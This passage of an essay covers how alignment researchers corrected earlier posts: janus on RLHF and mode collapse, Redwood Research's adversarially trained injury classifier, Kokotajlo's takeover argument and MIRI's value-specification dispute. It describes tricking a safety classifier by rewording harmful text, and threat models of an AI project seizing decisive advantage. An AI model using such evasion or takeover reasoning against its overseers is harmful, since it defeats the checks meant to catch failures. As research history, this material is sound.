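Soon after the follow-up appeared, a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had released a guide to its models. According to the guide, OpenAI had used RLHF for a newer model, text-davinci-003, but had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". People rated answers written by various models, and OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers that scored 7 out of 7 and on demonstrations written by people. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, with no equivalent of RLHF's reward model.

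janus's title might still have been partly right. Another commenter had asked Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, which models wrote the highly rated answers. Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF and had already collapsed, text-davinci-002 could have copied the habit from them. RLHF would then be the original cause, with fine-tuning only passing it on.

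The commenter who first reported the guide found this plausible. In RLHF, a model learns from its own output, so a small preference can reinforce itself, while fine-tuning trains the model to copy answers it didn't choose. But the commenter also thought the idea would be hard to test on OpenAI's models, because outsiders didn't know what data the company had used or how it had produced them.

The header note doesn't include any of this. In a copy that lists links to the post from as late as March 2026, the note still describes the side note as all that OpenAI has published on the difference, as far as janus knows. It ends "pending further revelations", although these had come within weeks, in the comments on the follow-up.

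### A test four months later

On 20 March 2023, another post from Conjecture tested the connection between RLHF and mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared a base model with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF. It measured the entropy of each model's next-word predictions. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it is nearly certain of one, so mode collapse should lower it.

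On janus's original prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97. The author compared the models on two of janus's prompts and two new ones, which imitated a Python session and a command line, and found no clear pattern of higher entropy in the base model. The measurements were rough because OpenAI's interface didn't report the probability of every word, so the author could only put an upper limit on the missing entropy.

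The author also reran another of janus's examples, about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. janus had asked text-davinci-002 for a story told by the lawyer whom LaMDA hired through Lemoine, and the narrator kept leaving soon after the story began. The base model davinci often did the same in the new test. Somebody left in six of its ten completions, three got stuck repeating the same few lines, and one did neither.

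This evidence is weaker than it looks. The author ran davinci at a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's answers more alike because the model picks its most likely words more often. The author also gave no matching count for text-davinci-002. The result shows that the narrator can leave even when the model has had no extra training, but not that this happens as often with the base model as with text-davinci-002.

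The author's explanation was that RLHF usually penalizes moving too far from the base model's probabilities, which limits how narrow the output can become, and that ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But in the comments, the author mentioned a paper by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that this penalty may be irrelevant.

The author also took the result as evidence that RLHF samples hadn't caused the collapse in text-davinci-002, since text-davinci-003, the RLHF model they had tested, showed none. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so it can't have written the samples OpenAI used to train text-davinci-002, and the test gives no direct evidence about the earlier models that did.

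Commenters raised two main objections, and the author responded to both. The first was that davinci was the wrong base model, because OpenAI had built both of the newer models on code-davinci-002. janus had suspected this in a footnote. The author added the right model to the comparison, thanked the commenters in the text, and marked one of the results as "somewhat weaker than hoped". After this change, the base model was no longer clearly the least varied on any prompt. A statement that the base model has the lowest entropy remains in the post, with the qualification below it.

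The second objection was to the measure. A commenter who had spent hours writing poetry with these models found text-davinci-003 much more monotonous than text-davinci-002, which was more monotonous than davinci. A model may have many choices for each next word and still steer every story to a wedding, just as a strong chess player may have several good moves at every turn and still win every game. The commenter suggested measuring how similar whole texts are in meaning. The author had tried this with OpenAI's tool for comparing texts, but gave up because it showed large differences between similar answers.

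The author replied that they had never meant to claim that janus's results were wrong. They also added a note about OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which came out after they had written the post and gives an example of RLHF making a model's probabilities less varied. This left a narrower claim, that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people on the site assumed and that the author knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more of it than fine-tuning.

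### Later evidence

Researchers have since compared training stages on models whose training they know in detail. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, repeated the random-number test on Meta's Llama 3.1. They collected 1,500 numbers between 0 and 10 from the base model and from each of four further-trained versions. All four strongly favoured 7, and the version with only supervised fine-tuning spread its answers most evenly of the four. This result is closer to janus's original suspicion than to the March 2023 result, although 7 was also the base model's most common answer.

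Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that where diversity collapses depends heavily on the training data. They studied the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, and measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning. One line of models lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning on examples from just two other models. A second line, fine-tuned on more varied examples, had lost 38% by the end of that stage and another 23% when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

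Those figures don't rule out RLHF as a cause, because the rewards in that reinforcement learning came from checks such as whether an answer to a maths problem was correct, not from human ratings. The study that comes closest to the claim in janus's first title therefore doesn't test it. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, a 2026 paper on why stories by language models are so alike, dates the problem's first appearance in these models to the introduction of both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

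## Redwood Research's notice that its own report was too positive

janus could remove the false claim by cutting three words from a title. Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment laboratory, had a harder job with a report that it posted in May 2022, because almost everything in it was true. The figures that showed how little the main technique had achieved were in the post for anyone to read. In September the team wrote that the post had still given a misleading impression, explained why in a second post, and put a notice on the first.

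### Stories without injuries

Redwood Research published *High-stakes alignment via adversarial training* on 5 May 2022. The team was worried about AI systems whose worst mistakes would be irreversible, so that behaving well nearly all the time isn't enough. To practise on a small version of this problem, it had a language model read three sentences of a story and write one more, and it counted a new sentence in which anybody was injured as a catastrophe. The team picked injuries more or less arbitrarily, but wanted a kind of failure that people can recognise and no simple program can check for.

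The stories came from a fan fiction site. The team accidentally sorted them alphabetically before sampling, so it ended up with a great many about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, called this "a random mistake" in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's popular account of the project, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, features the character in its title.

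The team left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to estimate the chance that a new sentence describes an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. Adversarial training means looking for sentences the classifier gets wrong, adding them to its training data with the right labels, and retraining it.

Redwood produced adversarial examples in three ways. Contractors first wrote 1,492 deceptive examples from scratch. OpenAI's GPT-3 then paraphrased these into another 12,514. Finally, contractors created 4,904 more by taking passages that already contained injuries and rewording them with the help of software until the classifier let them through. The software highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate and offered replacements for any word, ranked by how much each would lower that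 estimate.

### The results as told in May

Without a filter, about 2.4% of the sentences contained an injury. The team estimated that the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, reduced this to 0.003%. This was largely due to a very strict threshold, which let a sentence through only if the estimated chance of injury was below about 0.2%. The filter rejected more than half of the sentences that the story-writing model proposed. Even so, people comparing the results preferred the unfiltered sentences only about 51% of the time.

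Adversarial training, the subject of the post, brought the estimate to 0.002%, with large error bars. The post summarises *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which gives the underlying counts. Out of 2,447 injurious sentences from ordinary stories, the baseline classifier and the fully trained version each missed two.

Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool on purpose. Contractors using the software took 13 minutes on average to find an example that got past the baseline and 26 minutes to find one that got past the final version.

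The team reported all of this in the post, but put the favorable findings first. The result on ordinary stories had the heading "Adversarial training didn't hurt in-distribution performance", and the team added that it hadn't helped either only in the last sentence of the text below. The team also called its attack about 1,000 times cheaper than labelling random sentences, since the contractors' 13 minutes cost about $8 and finding a failure by random labelling would cost $10,000. In the summary, the team wrote that the work "constitutes progress towards techniques that may substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment", in which an AI system would behave well during training while pursuing some other goal.

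### The verdict in September

On 17 September, Ziegler, who posts as dmz, published the team's reassessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. "Alas, we fell well short of that target," he wrote. Adversarial training had not reduced random failures or eliminated egregious ones.

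The example he gave does not seem borderline. A colleague had used the rewriting software to produce a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough for the sentence to pass. Finding this example took about 40 minutes.

Ziegler thought he understood some of the reasons. The team had asked contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors wrote sentences that only hinted at one. In a typical example, a character's remark implies that the person she is talking to slit somebody's throat the day before. The training data contained few examples as blatant as the exploding eyes, and the classifier had learned little even from those. With its threshold set at 50%, the classifier passed more than 99% of a held-out set of contractors' rewrites, most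 of which contained injuries.

He also questioned the improvement the team had measured. Contractors tended to reuse a few tricks, and the team had updated the classifier only once while they were using the software. He suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning the signs of these particular attacks, without becoming more reliable on anything else. This was a more serious admission than the one about random failures, because the doubling from 13 to 26 minutes was the May post's best evidence that adversarial training worked.

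He remained excited about adversarial training. He thought the team had made too many poor choices for the project to be a proper test, so he didn't conclude that the method fails. Of the May post, he wrote, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished."

### Two notes on the old post

The team made two additions to the May post and otherwise seems to have left the argument and results unchanged. In the first, a header note, the team concedes that the tone was "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results" and links to the September post. The note is undated, like janus's, and milder than the September post, where the team wrote that the results fell "well short" and the impression was "misleading".

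The second note is much further down, under the heading "Surprisingly rich conceptual considerations". The team now finds the questions in that part subtler than it had thought, and its members "no longer completely stand by" their claims there. In the September follow-up, Ziegler mentions only the header, so a reader who goes straight to that post won't learn that the team has partly withdrawn anything else.

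Three separate arguments follow the second note, and it doesn't identify the doubtful ones. Two can be guessed from what Ziegler said elsewhere.

In one of them, the team considers whether to retrain the story-writing model to avoid injuries by itself. In May it thought filtering was probably enough and might add only 0.1% to the running cost. In September Ziegler wrote that the team could have made a retrained story-writing model its end product. If the team had also defined injury more narrowly, that model could have failed only if it knew how to describe an injury, whereas the classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence. He thought failures of the first kind were closer to the dangers the team cares about, which come from capable systems.

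Another concerns training a model to attack the classifier. The team argued in May that this shouldn't work. If the attacker and the classifier start from the same base model, they have roughly the same knowledge, so the classifier should have been able to learn to catch any injuries the attacker can reliably produce. In the interview, which came out on 21 August, Filan objected that people would be labelling the attacker's output, and those labels would give the classifier new information. Ziegler replied that the claim was maybe "a little bit overstated" and agreed that such an attacker could be a good way to find weak spots. He still maintained that it couldn't reliably beat the classifier without much extra data. The team hadn't bothered to train an attacker in May, but in the final version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that they had no success in training one.

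In the same interview, Ziegler defended the last of the three, the team's decision to let contractors write sentences that the story-writing model would hardly ever produce. The team allowed this because a future system might deliberately do something unusual to get past its filter. Ziegler didn't say in the interview or in the September post that he had changed his mind about this.

### Correcting a number and correcting a tone

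Ziegler and colleagues also made an ordinary factual correction. In an earlier version of the paper, they claimed that their software made contractors ten times faster. The evidence was an informal trial with one contractor, who found an example every 20 minutes with the word-replacement feature and only one in three and a half hours without it. Ziegler repeated the tenfold figure in a comment on the May post.

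The team later timed more contractors. In the final version, Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors took 20 minutes without the software and 13 with it for the baseline classifier, and 44 minutes without it and 26 with it for the final classifier. The software made them about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which Ziegler rounded up to "twice as fast" in September. The final paper omits the tenfold claim, and its abstract no longer has the word "significantly" before "increased robustness". Another figure seems to have changed late. An online index still lists *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) with an abstract in which adversarial training triples the time that contractors need without the software. In the final version, it doubles that time.

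An author can fix a mistake like this by replacing the number, but the team couldn't correct the tone of the May post that way. Adversarial training really didn't hurt performance on ordinary stories, the attack really did take about 1,000 times less effort than random sampling, and the work may well have been progress towards better techniques. Changing "didn't hurt" to "didn't help" in the heading would only have replaced one true statement with another. The post misled readers through its order and emphasis and, for the 1,000 figure, its choice of comparison. To fix these, the team would have had to rewrite the post, and readers could then no longer have seen what the team was apologising for.

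One sentence near the start does come close to being false. It defines adversarial training as adding "examples of egregious failures" to the training data until the worst failures are no longer very bad. According to Ziegler's later account, the team hadn't trained on failures as egregious as the exploding eyes, and the worst failures were still very bad. An inline edit could have fixed the sentence.

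The header has the opposite weakness, because Redwood Research tells readers there to be less impressed in general but doesn't specify which results were weak. Below it, the team still writes that adversarial training made the classifiers "significantly harder to break", with no mention beside that claim of the suspicion that they had mostly learned to recognise one style of attack. A dated note there would have been more informative than the header. The follow-up did at least find an audience. In later listings it had 143 karma against 142 for the original post, while janus's follow-up got about a quarter of the karma of the post it corrected.

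### Readers or results

The public record doesn't make clear how much of this change came from readers. The clearest challenge was a comment on the May post by Oliver Habryka, who heads the LessWrong team. He asked, "did this whole thing actually work?" He had always expected the filter to catch most random failures, but he had hoped that adversarial training would make deliberate attacks many orders of magnitude harder, and it had only doubled the effort. He was tempted to say that the techniques hadn't substantially increased robustness, and noted that there was little about this in the post or the paper.

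Habryka saw this using only information in the post, but other readers missed it. One didn't understand why he said the improvement was only a doubling when the failure rate had fallen a thousandfold, until they found the post's sentence about 13 and 26 minutes. Another congratulated the team on the thousandfold drop, nearly all of which came from the baseline classifier and its strict threshold.

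Ziegler wished that the post had included more of an answer to Habryka's question, and wrote that he "100% was hoping for more". But he still called the classifier "quite robust in an absolute sense" and guessed that somebody without the software would need at least several hours to find a clear failure, though nobody had tried on the final version. (The exploding eyes took 40 minutes with the software, so they don't disprove the guess.)

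In the interview with Filan, he called the results "a little bit disappointing" and said they "weren't that impressive". He had also already concluded that the team should have used a narrower definition of injury, which was one of the main lessons of the September post. So he had reached much of the post's verdict at least four weeks before he published it. Filan had asked him how good he thought the results were, but he sounds as if he had already thought about it.

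The rest came from the team's own work. It found the exploding eyes and properly timed the software in experiments that it ran after publishing the paper. Another commenter had objected to the comparison of $8 with $10,000, because contractors without the software would still find failures far faster than random sampling does. Ziegler answered "That's right" and pointed to the new timings, which addressed the objection. His reply doesn't make clear whether the objection had prompted the experiment.

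Ziegler never explains why the team reconsidered the tone of its post. In September he thanked Habryka, the first post's sharpest critic, and three others for detailed feedback on the new draft, so Habryka did contribute to the correction. But I think it would be unfair to the team to call Habryka the cause, since Ziegler had agreed at once that he was disappointed.

The comments on the September post are mostly technical. One reader found that GPT-3 could spot the exploding eyes if it went through the passage step by step, and a member of the team answered that an example designed to fool one model will naturally be easier for another. Nobody asked for a stronger retraction. Nathan Helm-Burger thought the new post might be unfairly negative, since "a task unfinished is not necessarily a task failed". Habryka returned to the post in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2022. He was glad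 that the team had been able to say "oops" and move on, and believed the team hadn't made a similar error since.

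## The annual review, and an author who argued against his own post

Habryka's verdict on Redwood's project and Turner's rewrite of his power-seeking post both came out of LessWrong's annual review. Every winter, users nominate, review and vote on posts that are between one and two years old. LessWrong calls this "kind of like our site's peer review process", although journals review papers before publication. The site waits at least a year so that hype has time to fade and flaws have time to surface.

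The annual review gives authors a regular chance to say whether an old post still holds up. In January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo used it to recommend against his own post because he had found a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed.

### From nomination to display

The process takes about two months, and the LessWrong team adjusts the rules from year to year. Recent rounds begin with two weeks of preliminary voting, in which a post needs positive votes from at least two people to advance. For the next four weeks, users write reviews, which are special comments on the posts, and argue about them. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, which lasts another two weeks.

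The final vote is quadratic, with each extra unit of strength using one more point than the unit before. In the round for posts from 2024, each voter had 500 points. A vote of strength 1 used 1 point, strength 4 used 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), and strength 9 used 45, so a voter could give strength 9 to eleven posts or strength 4 to fifty. Voters can show how strongly they feel, but strong votes for a few favourites leave far fewer points for other posts. They can also vote against a post, and they have to skim its reviews before they finalise their vote.

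The team then gives more weight to votes from users with high karma and displays about 50 winners on the Best of LessWrong page. If a critical review of a winning post has at least 10 karma, the site shows the review whenever it features the post. One of the leading posts in the round for 2023 was about AI control, which means using AI systems safely even if they may be working against their users. People who skim the winners see John Wentworth's objection beside it.

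### What the organisers ask of authors

In *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, Habryka (2020) asked authors to note where they disagreed with their critics, help arrange follow-up work and, if they had time, update their posts in response. He also saw the review as a time to correct minor errors and clean up prose. In *2020 Review*, Vaniver (2021) asked reviewers to test whether a post's speculation had turned out to be right, and whether any major criticism was visible to later readers.

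In the early rounds, the team printed the winners as books, which gave authors a rough deadline. An author whose post might win could revise it at any time before the book came out, though the organisers preferred revisions before the vote. The volume for 2019 went on sale in December 2021, almost eleven months after the results, and included a few new postscripts by authors. The last printed set covers posts from 2020. Later winners appear on the website with their own artwork, so authors no longer have a printing date to work towards.

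Few authors rewrote their posts even in the first round, which covered 2018. A member of the LessWrong team counted at least three substantial rewrites, two of them by people who worked for the site. He would have liked far more. Ideally, the review would identify what was inadequate about the best posts, and authors would make real improvements before the book appeared. He admitted this was a lot to ask of busy people.

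Some users didn't want authors to rewrite old posts. One thought heavy editing made a post less alive, because readers lost touch with how the author was thinking at the time, and added that nobody writes a textbook by editing old papers. Another worried that comments would lose their meaning once the text above them changed, and suggested leaving the original unchanged and linking to the new version. The team had already partly addressed this objection by giving posts rewritten in that round the same public version history as Yudkowsky's essays.

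### One post in a hundred

LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. In the review that ended in February 2026, they nominated 671 of them (about 14%). Of those 671, 196 (about 4% of the year's posts) received at least one review and a positive vote total, and the site displays 50 (about 1%). Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, but only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes.

The number of reviewers has not kept up with the number of posts. In *2018 Review*, Pace (2020) reports that 39 users wrote 120 reviews in the first round. About 1,500 posts were in contention that year, so there was one reviewer for every 38 posts, compared with one for every 51 for 2024.

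The annual review will almost certainly miss a wrong post that was never popular. Somebody has to vote for a post before anybody has reason to review it, and about 86% of posts don't get that far. Errors in those posts can still do harm, because people can find an old post through a search or a link without knowing how LessWrong users rated it.

One user suggested an "anti-review" to find highly upvoted posts that turned out to be false or badly confused, arguing that the existing process doesn't try to prove anything wrong. Someone replied that anyone could already find such posts by comparing the most upvoted ones with the review results, and that people occasionally nominate a post because they think it is bad and want others to look at it again. That comparison shows which posts have fallen out of favour, but a post can fall out of favour without containing a mistake.

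The rules can also discourage criticism, because a critic who writes the first review of a nominated post puts that post on the ballot. Another user noticed this and said the alternative was to wait for somebody to praise the post before criticising it. The user proposed letting reviewers mark a review as critical so that it wouldn't count towards the review requirement. Someone on the organisers' side replied that any review also brings the post back to the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

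### Kokotajlo's argument in 2019

People who expected a soft takeoff often concluded that no AI project would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Kokotajlo (2019) challenged this view, which he had heard several times from people worried about AI, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He used "soft takeoff" for the scenario Paul Christiano expected, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with growth spread over many projects. In an older picture, one project would build an AI that rapidly improved itself and left everyone else behind.

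A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources that would allow its holder to take over the world, though the holder may be too cautious or too ethical to try. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and still thought a single project, or a single AI, had a 30% or greater chance of gaining such an advantage.

He started from military history. He thought Germany in 1939 would have been a strong favourite in a war against the entire world of 1910, and that one warship of a new type could often have defeated a whole fleet of the old type. A lead of about 30 years would therefore have been enough to win during the industrial era. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. He thought a lead of about a year was normal for technology projects.

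He then had to show that a project could keep its lead. He imagined several projects that each make discoveries and either publish them or keep them secret. A project can use its own secrets and everything public. The one with the most secrets has the most to work with, so it makes new discoveries a little faster than its rivals and its lead grows. It doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it also benefits from what the rest of the world publishes.

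Kokotajlo gave two reasons why the secrets might last. Spying depends on people and institutions, so he didn't expect it to speed up as much as research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union had taken four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. Investors were also patient, as DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year and its parent company kept covering the losses.

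Christiano replied in the comments that a project that keeps its inventions to itself earns less than one that sells them, so it can afford less computing power and falls behind. Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought companies might sell AI services without revealing how they worked. Kokotajlo conceded that a hoarding project would lose some of its lead as its share of the money fell, though he thought a government could avoid this by taxing the whole economy to pay for its project. He had written the post on a blogging day at a summer programme and agreed that it was rushed. He added a line at the top promising a much better version within two weeks.

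### The mistake

Kokotajlo never wrote the better version because, while working on his response, he realised that one of the main steps was wrong. He had treated two kinds of lead as the same, the number of discoveries a project has that its rivals don't and the time its rivals would need to catch up. In his model the lead in discoveries grows, but his conclusion depended on the lead in time.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the leading project has 300 secret discoveries and its rivals make 100 a year. The rivals need three years to catch up. If everybody then works ten times faster, the rivals make 1,000 discoveries a year and catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret discoveries.

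Kokotajlo's historical case also required that larger number, since 30 years at the old pace is 3,000 discoveries. The leader had a tenth of the necessary lead before the acceleration and, with the same secrets, still has a tenth of it afterwards. Kokotajlo wrote in his review that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

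He illustrated the point with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway one after the other. The distance between them grows, but if the first car entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at full speed. This corresponds to a world where every project keeps all its discoveries secret, which is the leader's best case. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The gap in metres then grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

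The repaired version keeps much of the original argument. Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough and that such leads are reasonably common. But he now thought a project responsible for only a small part of the world's progress would find it very hard to keep one. The advantages of being in front, such as attracting talent and investment, would have to be very strong to make up for the automatic loss. He thought an uneven takeoff was a more likely route. It would probably be enough, in his view, for a single company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

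He didn't give a new probability to replace his estimate of 30% or more, so it's hard to know how much he had changed his mind. He also admitted he was confused, because he still saw history as full of rapid takeovers, but his corrected model made them look difficult.

A commenter asked whether the power to take over might depend on the number of secrets instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo said "maybe", called his model "a bit janky" and hoped somebody would find a better one. In the example, the leader's advantage in secrets doesn't shrink, but it starts far short of what a takeover would require.

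### Recommending against his own post

Kokotajlo published the review as a separate post on 10 January 2021, the day before the discussion phase was due to end. In the second sentence, he recommended that the original not be included among the winners.

By then he had known about the flaw for roughly a year, since he says he noticed it a few months after writing the post. He thanked Jacob Lagerros, who had helped to produce the first set of books, for nudging him to write the review and "finally get all this off my chest". This is good evidence that the annual review can produce corrections that wouldn't otherwise appear. Kokotajlo already knew he was wrong, but without an occasion to say so, he might have left the promise of a better version at the top of the post indefinitely.

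He wrote that the original commenters had often attacked the step that failed, but for other reasons. He found the real problem while trying to answer them.

One reader praised Kokotajlo for isolating a specific mistake but disagreed with his recommendation, partly because the title says only that a soft takeoff *can* lead to a decisive advantage, which was still true. Kokotajlo agreed about the title, but he thought his corrected argument supported something close to the opposite conclusion, and that rewriting the post would turn it into the review he had just published. The reader then offered to add a review under the original so that voters wouldn't miss the discussion under the other post. Another user decided to take Kokotajlo at his word and wait for the newer post to become eligible. *2019 Review* (Raemon and Habryka, 2021), which announced the results three weeks later, doesn't list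 the original among the top 15.

Kokotajlo also edited the original, but only at the top. After the promise of a new version, he added that he had never written it because he had discovered "a big mistake", and he linked to the review. The added line is undated and doesn't identify the step that failed. The text below it is unchanged from 2019, including the estimate of 30% or more. The review explains the mistake unusually clearly, and even readers who don't open it learn that he no longer trusts the argument. A copy on the website of AI Impacts, a research group, still has the promise without the correction.

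### Other authors on their own alignment posts

In the review for 2024, one author began his self-review by calling his post "badly written" and saying it had "appropriately" received a lot of pushback. The post was about a common analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, but people want many other things and often choose to have few children. Many alignment researchers take this as a warning that training an AI system for one goal may give it others.

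The author conceded in the self-review that evolution had not aligned humans with fitness alone. The author then addressed a narrower claim they had sometimes heard, that evolution *couldn't possibly* have given humans fitness as a goal. Like Kokotajlo, this author accepted that readers had been right to object, but blamed the writing and tried to restate the point. The restatement is in a comment, so people who read only the post won't see it.

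Authors also use self-reviews to defend their work. Another 2024 post argued that powerful AI systems are likely to end up with goals their developers didn't intend. One of its two authors wrote in the review that the post was still pretty good and that he stood by its arguments. He valued it because few posts try to explain why this problem is likely, not just possible.

A third author had written a series of dialogues to explore doubts about the pessimistic case on alignment. In a self-review, the author explained that the less pessimistic character had a fool's name so that the author could explore the ideas without staking a reputation on them. Later readers can learn from this how committed the author was to the character's views, which an epistemic status at the top of the post would normally state, though the explanation doesn't correct any claim.

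Sometimes an author explains a post better only after the vote. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant co-wrote *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post about the risks of building AI systems that contain models of people. A colleague was sad to see it ranked so low in the results, and a discussion began in the comments below. A critic went through the post's arguments one by one and found most of them weak. For example, the post recommends keeping information about human preferences out of an AI system so that people can use those preferences as an independent check on what it does. The critic replied that a system that passes such a check must already contain some information about what people want.

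Garrabrant then wrote that the post had "probably failed to communicate my true reason". He thought it would be very hard to separate safe from dangerous reasoning about people, and that it might be easier to build a system that thinks only about something like better transistors and to watch for any sign that it had started thinking about people.

This substantially changed the case for the post, and voters had no chance to consider it. The colleague regretted not writing a review while voting was open. He had been short of time, couldn't see how the vote was going, and had felt it was uncouth to praise a post in a review without giving detailed reasons.

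### Who does the reviewing

In the first two rounds of the review, a post's karma had little correlation with its result in the vote, according to Raemon and Habryka. Habryka took this as an important check on whether the review was worth the effort, since a vote that only reproduced the karma ranking would be pointless. But the vote's ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. After the first round, Raemon worried that people had voted on how prestigious a post should be, when he had wanted to know how true or useful it was.

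The voting system also favours the site's most active users. Someone who has read only a few of the nominated posts will struggle to spend 500 points well, and one commenter complained that this gives extra power to people who read nearly everything. The team's weighting by karma adds to the effect.

Rohin Shah raised a further difficulty with reviewing alignment posts when Raemon suggested a separate review for alignment research. Shah said that the Alignment Forum mostly represented one school of thought, and that many safety researchers at universities and AI companies took no part in it. He said OpenAI's safety team probably had more than ten members at the time, of whom only Christiano could reasonably count as part of the forum. He didn't expect either side's ratings of the other's work to be a good guide to its usefulness. A mistake shared by a whole school is therefore likely to survive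 the review, just as the error in the title of janus's post, about RLHF, went uncaught by its first commenters.

Reviewing is also hard work with little reward. In the first round, a few people wrote most of the reviews, and some said it felt like a job. In the second, one user publicly committed to writing reviews, ran out of time, and finished three on the last weekend, at about an hour each. The user was a little disappointed by the response, and another user observed that reviews tend to get less karma than posts. The team has offered money as well, including up to $2,000 for the best reviews and nominations of posts from 2019. Vanessa Kosoy won the top prize for reviews the year before, and Habryka quoted her criticism of Christiano's definition of alignment as an example.

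The organisers argue every year about whether the review is a good use of their time. The organiser who announced the round for 2024 was among the more sceptical, but he defended it as a way to check whether posts that had once excited people still made sense. If an idea had spread widely and turned out to be wrong, he wanted users to work out whether anyone could have caught the mistake at the time. He also mentioned trying to correct the people who had picked up the idea, though he said this "can be pretty hopeless".

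## Clarifying notes that critics did not accept: the dispute over "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

Kokotajlo and janus used the top of a post to admit an error. An author can also use that space to say that the post was right and that readers misread it. They then have to decide whether to trust the author's account of what an old post meant, when the author has an obvious interest in that account. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Matthew Barnett, who disagree about what GPT-4 shows, each added such a note to his own post, but neither note settled the argument.

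### A wish in a burning building

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, now on LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair, so you use the pump. Because it doesn't take instructions in English, you show it a photo of your mother and ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

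Each patch leaves another loophole, because people care about many things at once, such as their mother's health, her state of mind and perhaps the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that the only safe genie is one that "shares all your judgment criteria". He measures those criteria by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce them, which he thinks is finite but not small.

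### What Barnett thought GPT-4 had changed

Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on 5 October 2023. He argued that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all at MIRI, should probably expect alignment to be easier than they had thought.

Barnett's claim was about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of telling an AI system which outcomes are valuable. He took a solution to be an explicit function that could score any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would. He distinguished this from an AI system that only understands human values, since such a system might lie about them or stay silent.

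He then quoted MIRI's researchers to show that they had expected this to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional picture of AI.

GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether any given outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He said this would not make an AI system care about the function, but he thought it would still give people a function to put into the system. MIRI had counted finding one as a separate difficulty.

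### Knowing and caring

The standard reply is that MIRI's worry was always whether a machine would care about what people value, not whether it would know what they value. Bensinger titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, and Soares has written that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at any target at all, rather than choosing the target.

MIRI's researchers had made this reply before GPT-4 came out. In their 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in a footnote, they wrote that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals would still need to be built to pursue them. They compared such a system to people, who can learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraception.

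Barnett agreed that MIRI had always thought it would be hard to make a machine care, but denied that MIRI had thought only this part was hard. His best evidence is again Soares's 2017 talk. Soares said that most of the critical work lay in designing a process that learns human values and in connecting the result to the part of the system that pursues goals. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the connection ever mattered.

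Barnett also read Bensinger's title differently. On his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the utility function its programmers wrote (the rule that scores outcomes for it), but not about what they meant to write. It goes wrong because the programmers specified the wrong values, and Barnett thought GPT-4 had made specifying the right ones easier.

### Yudkowsky's note

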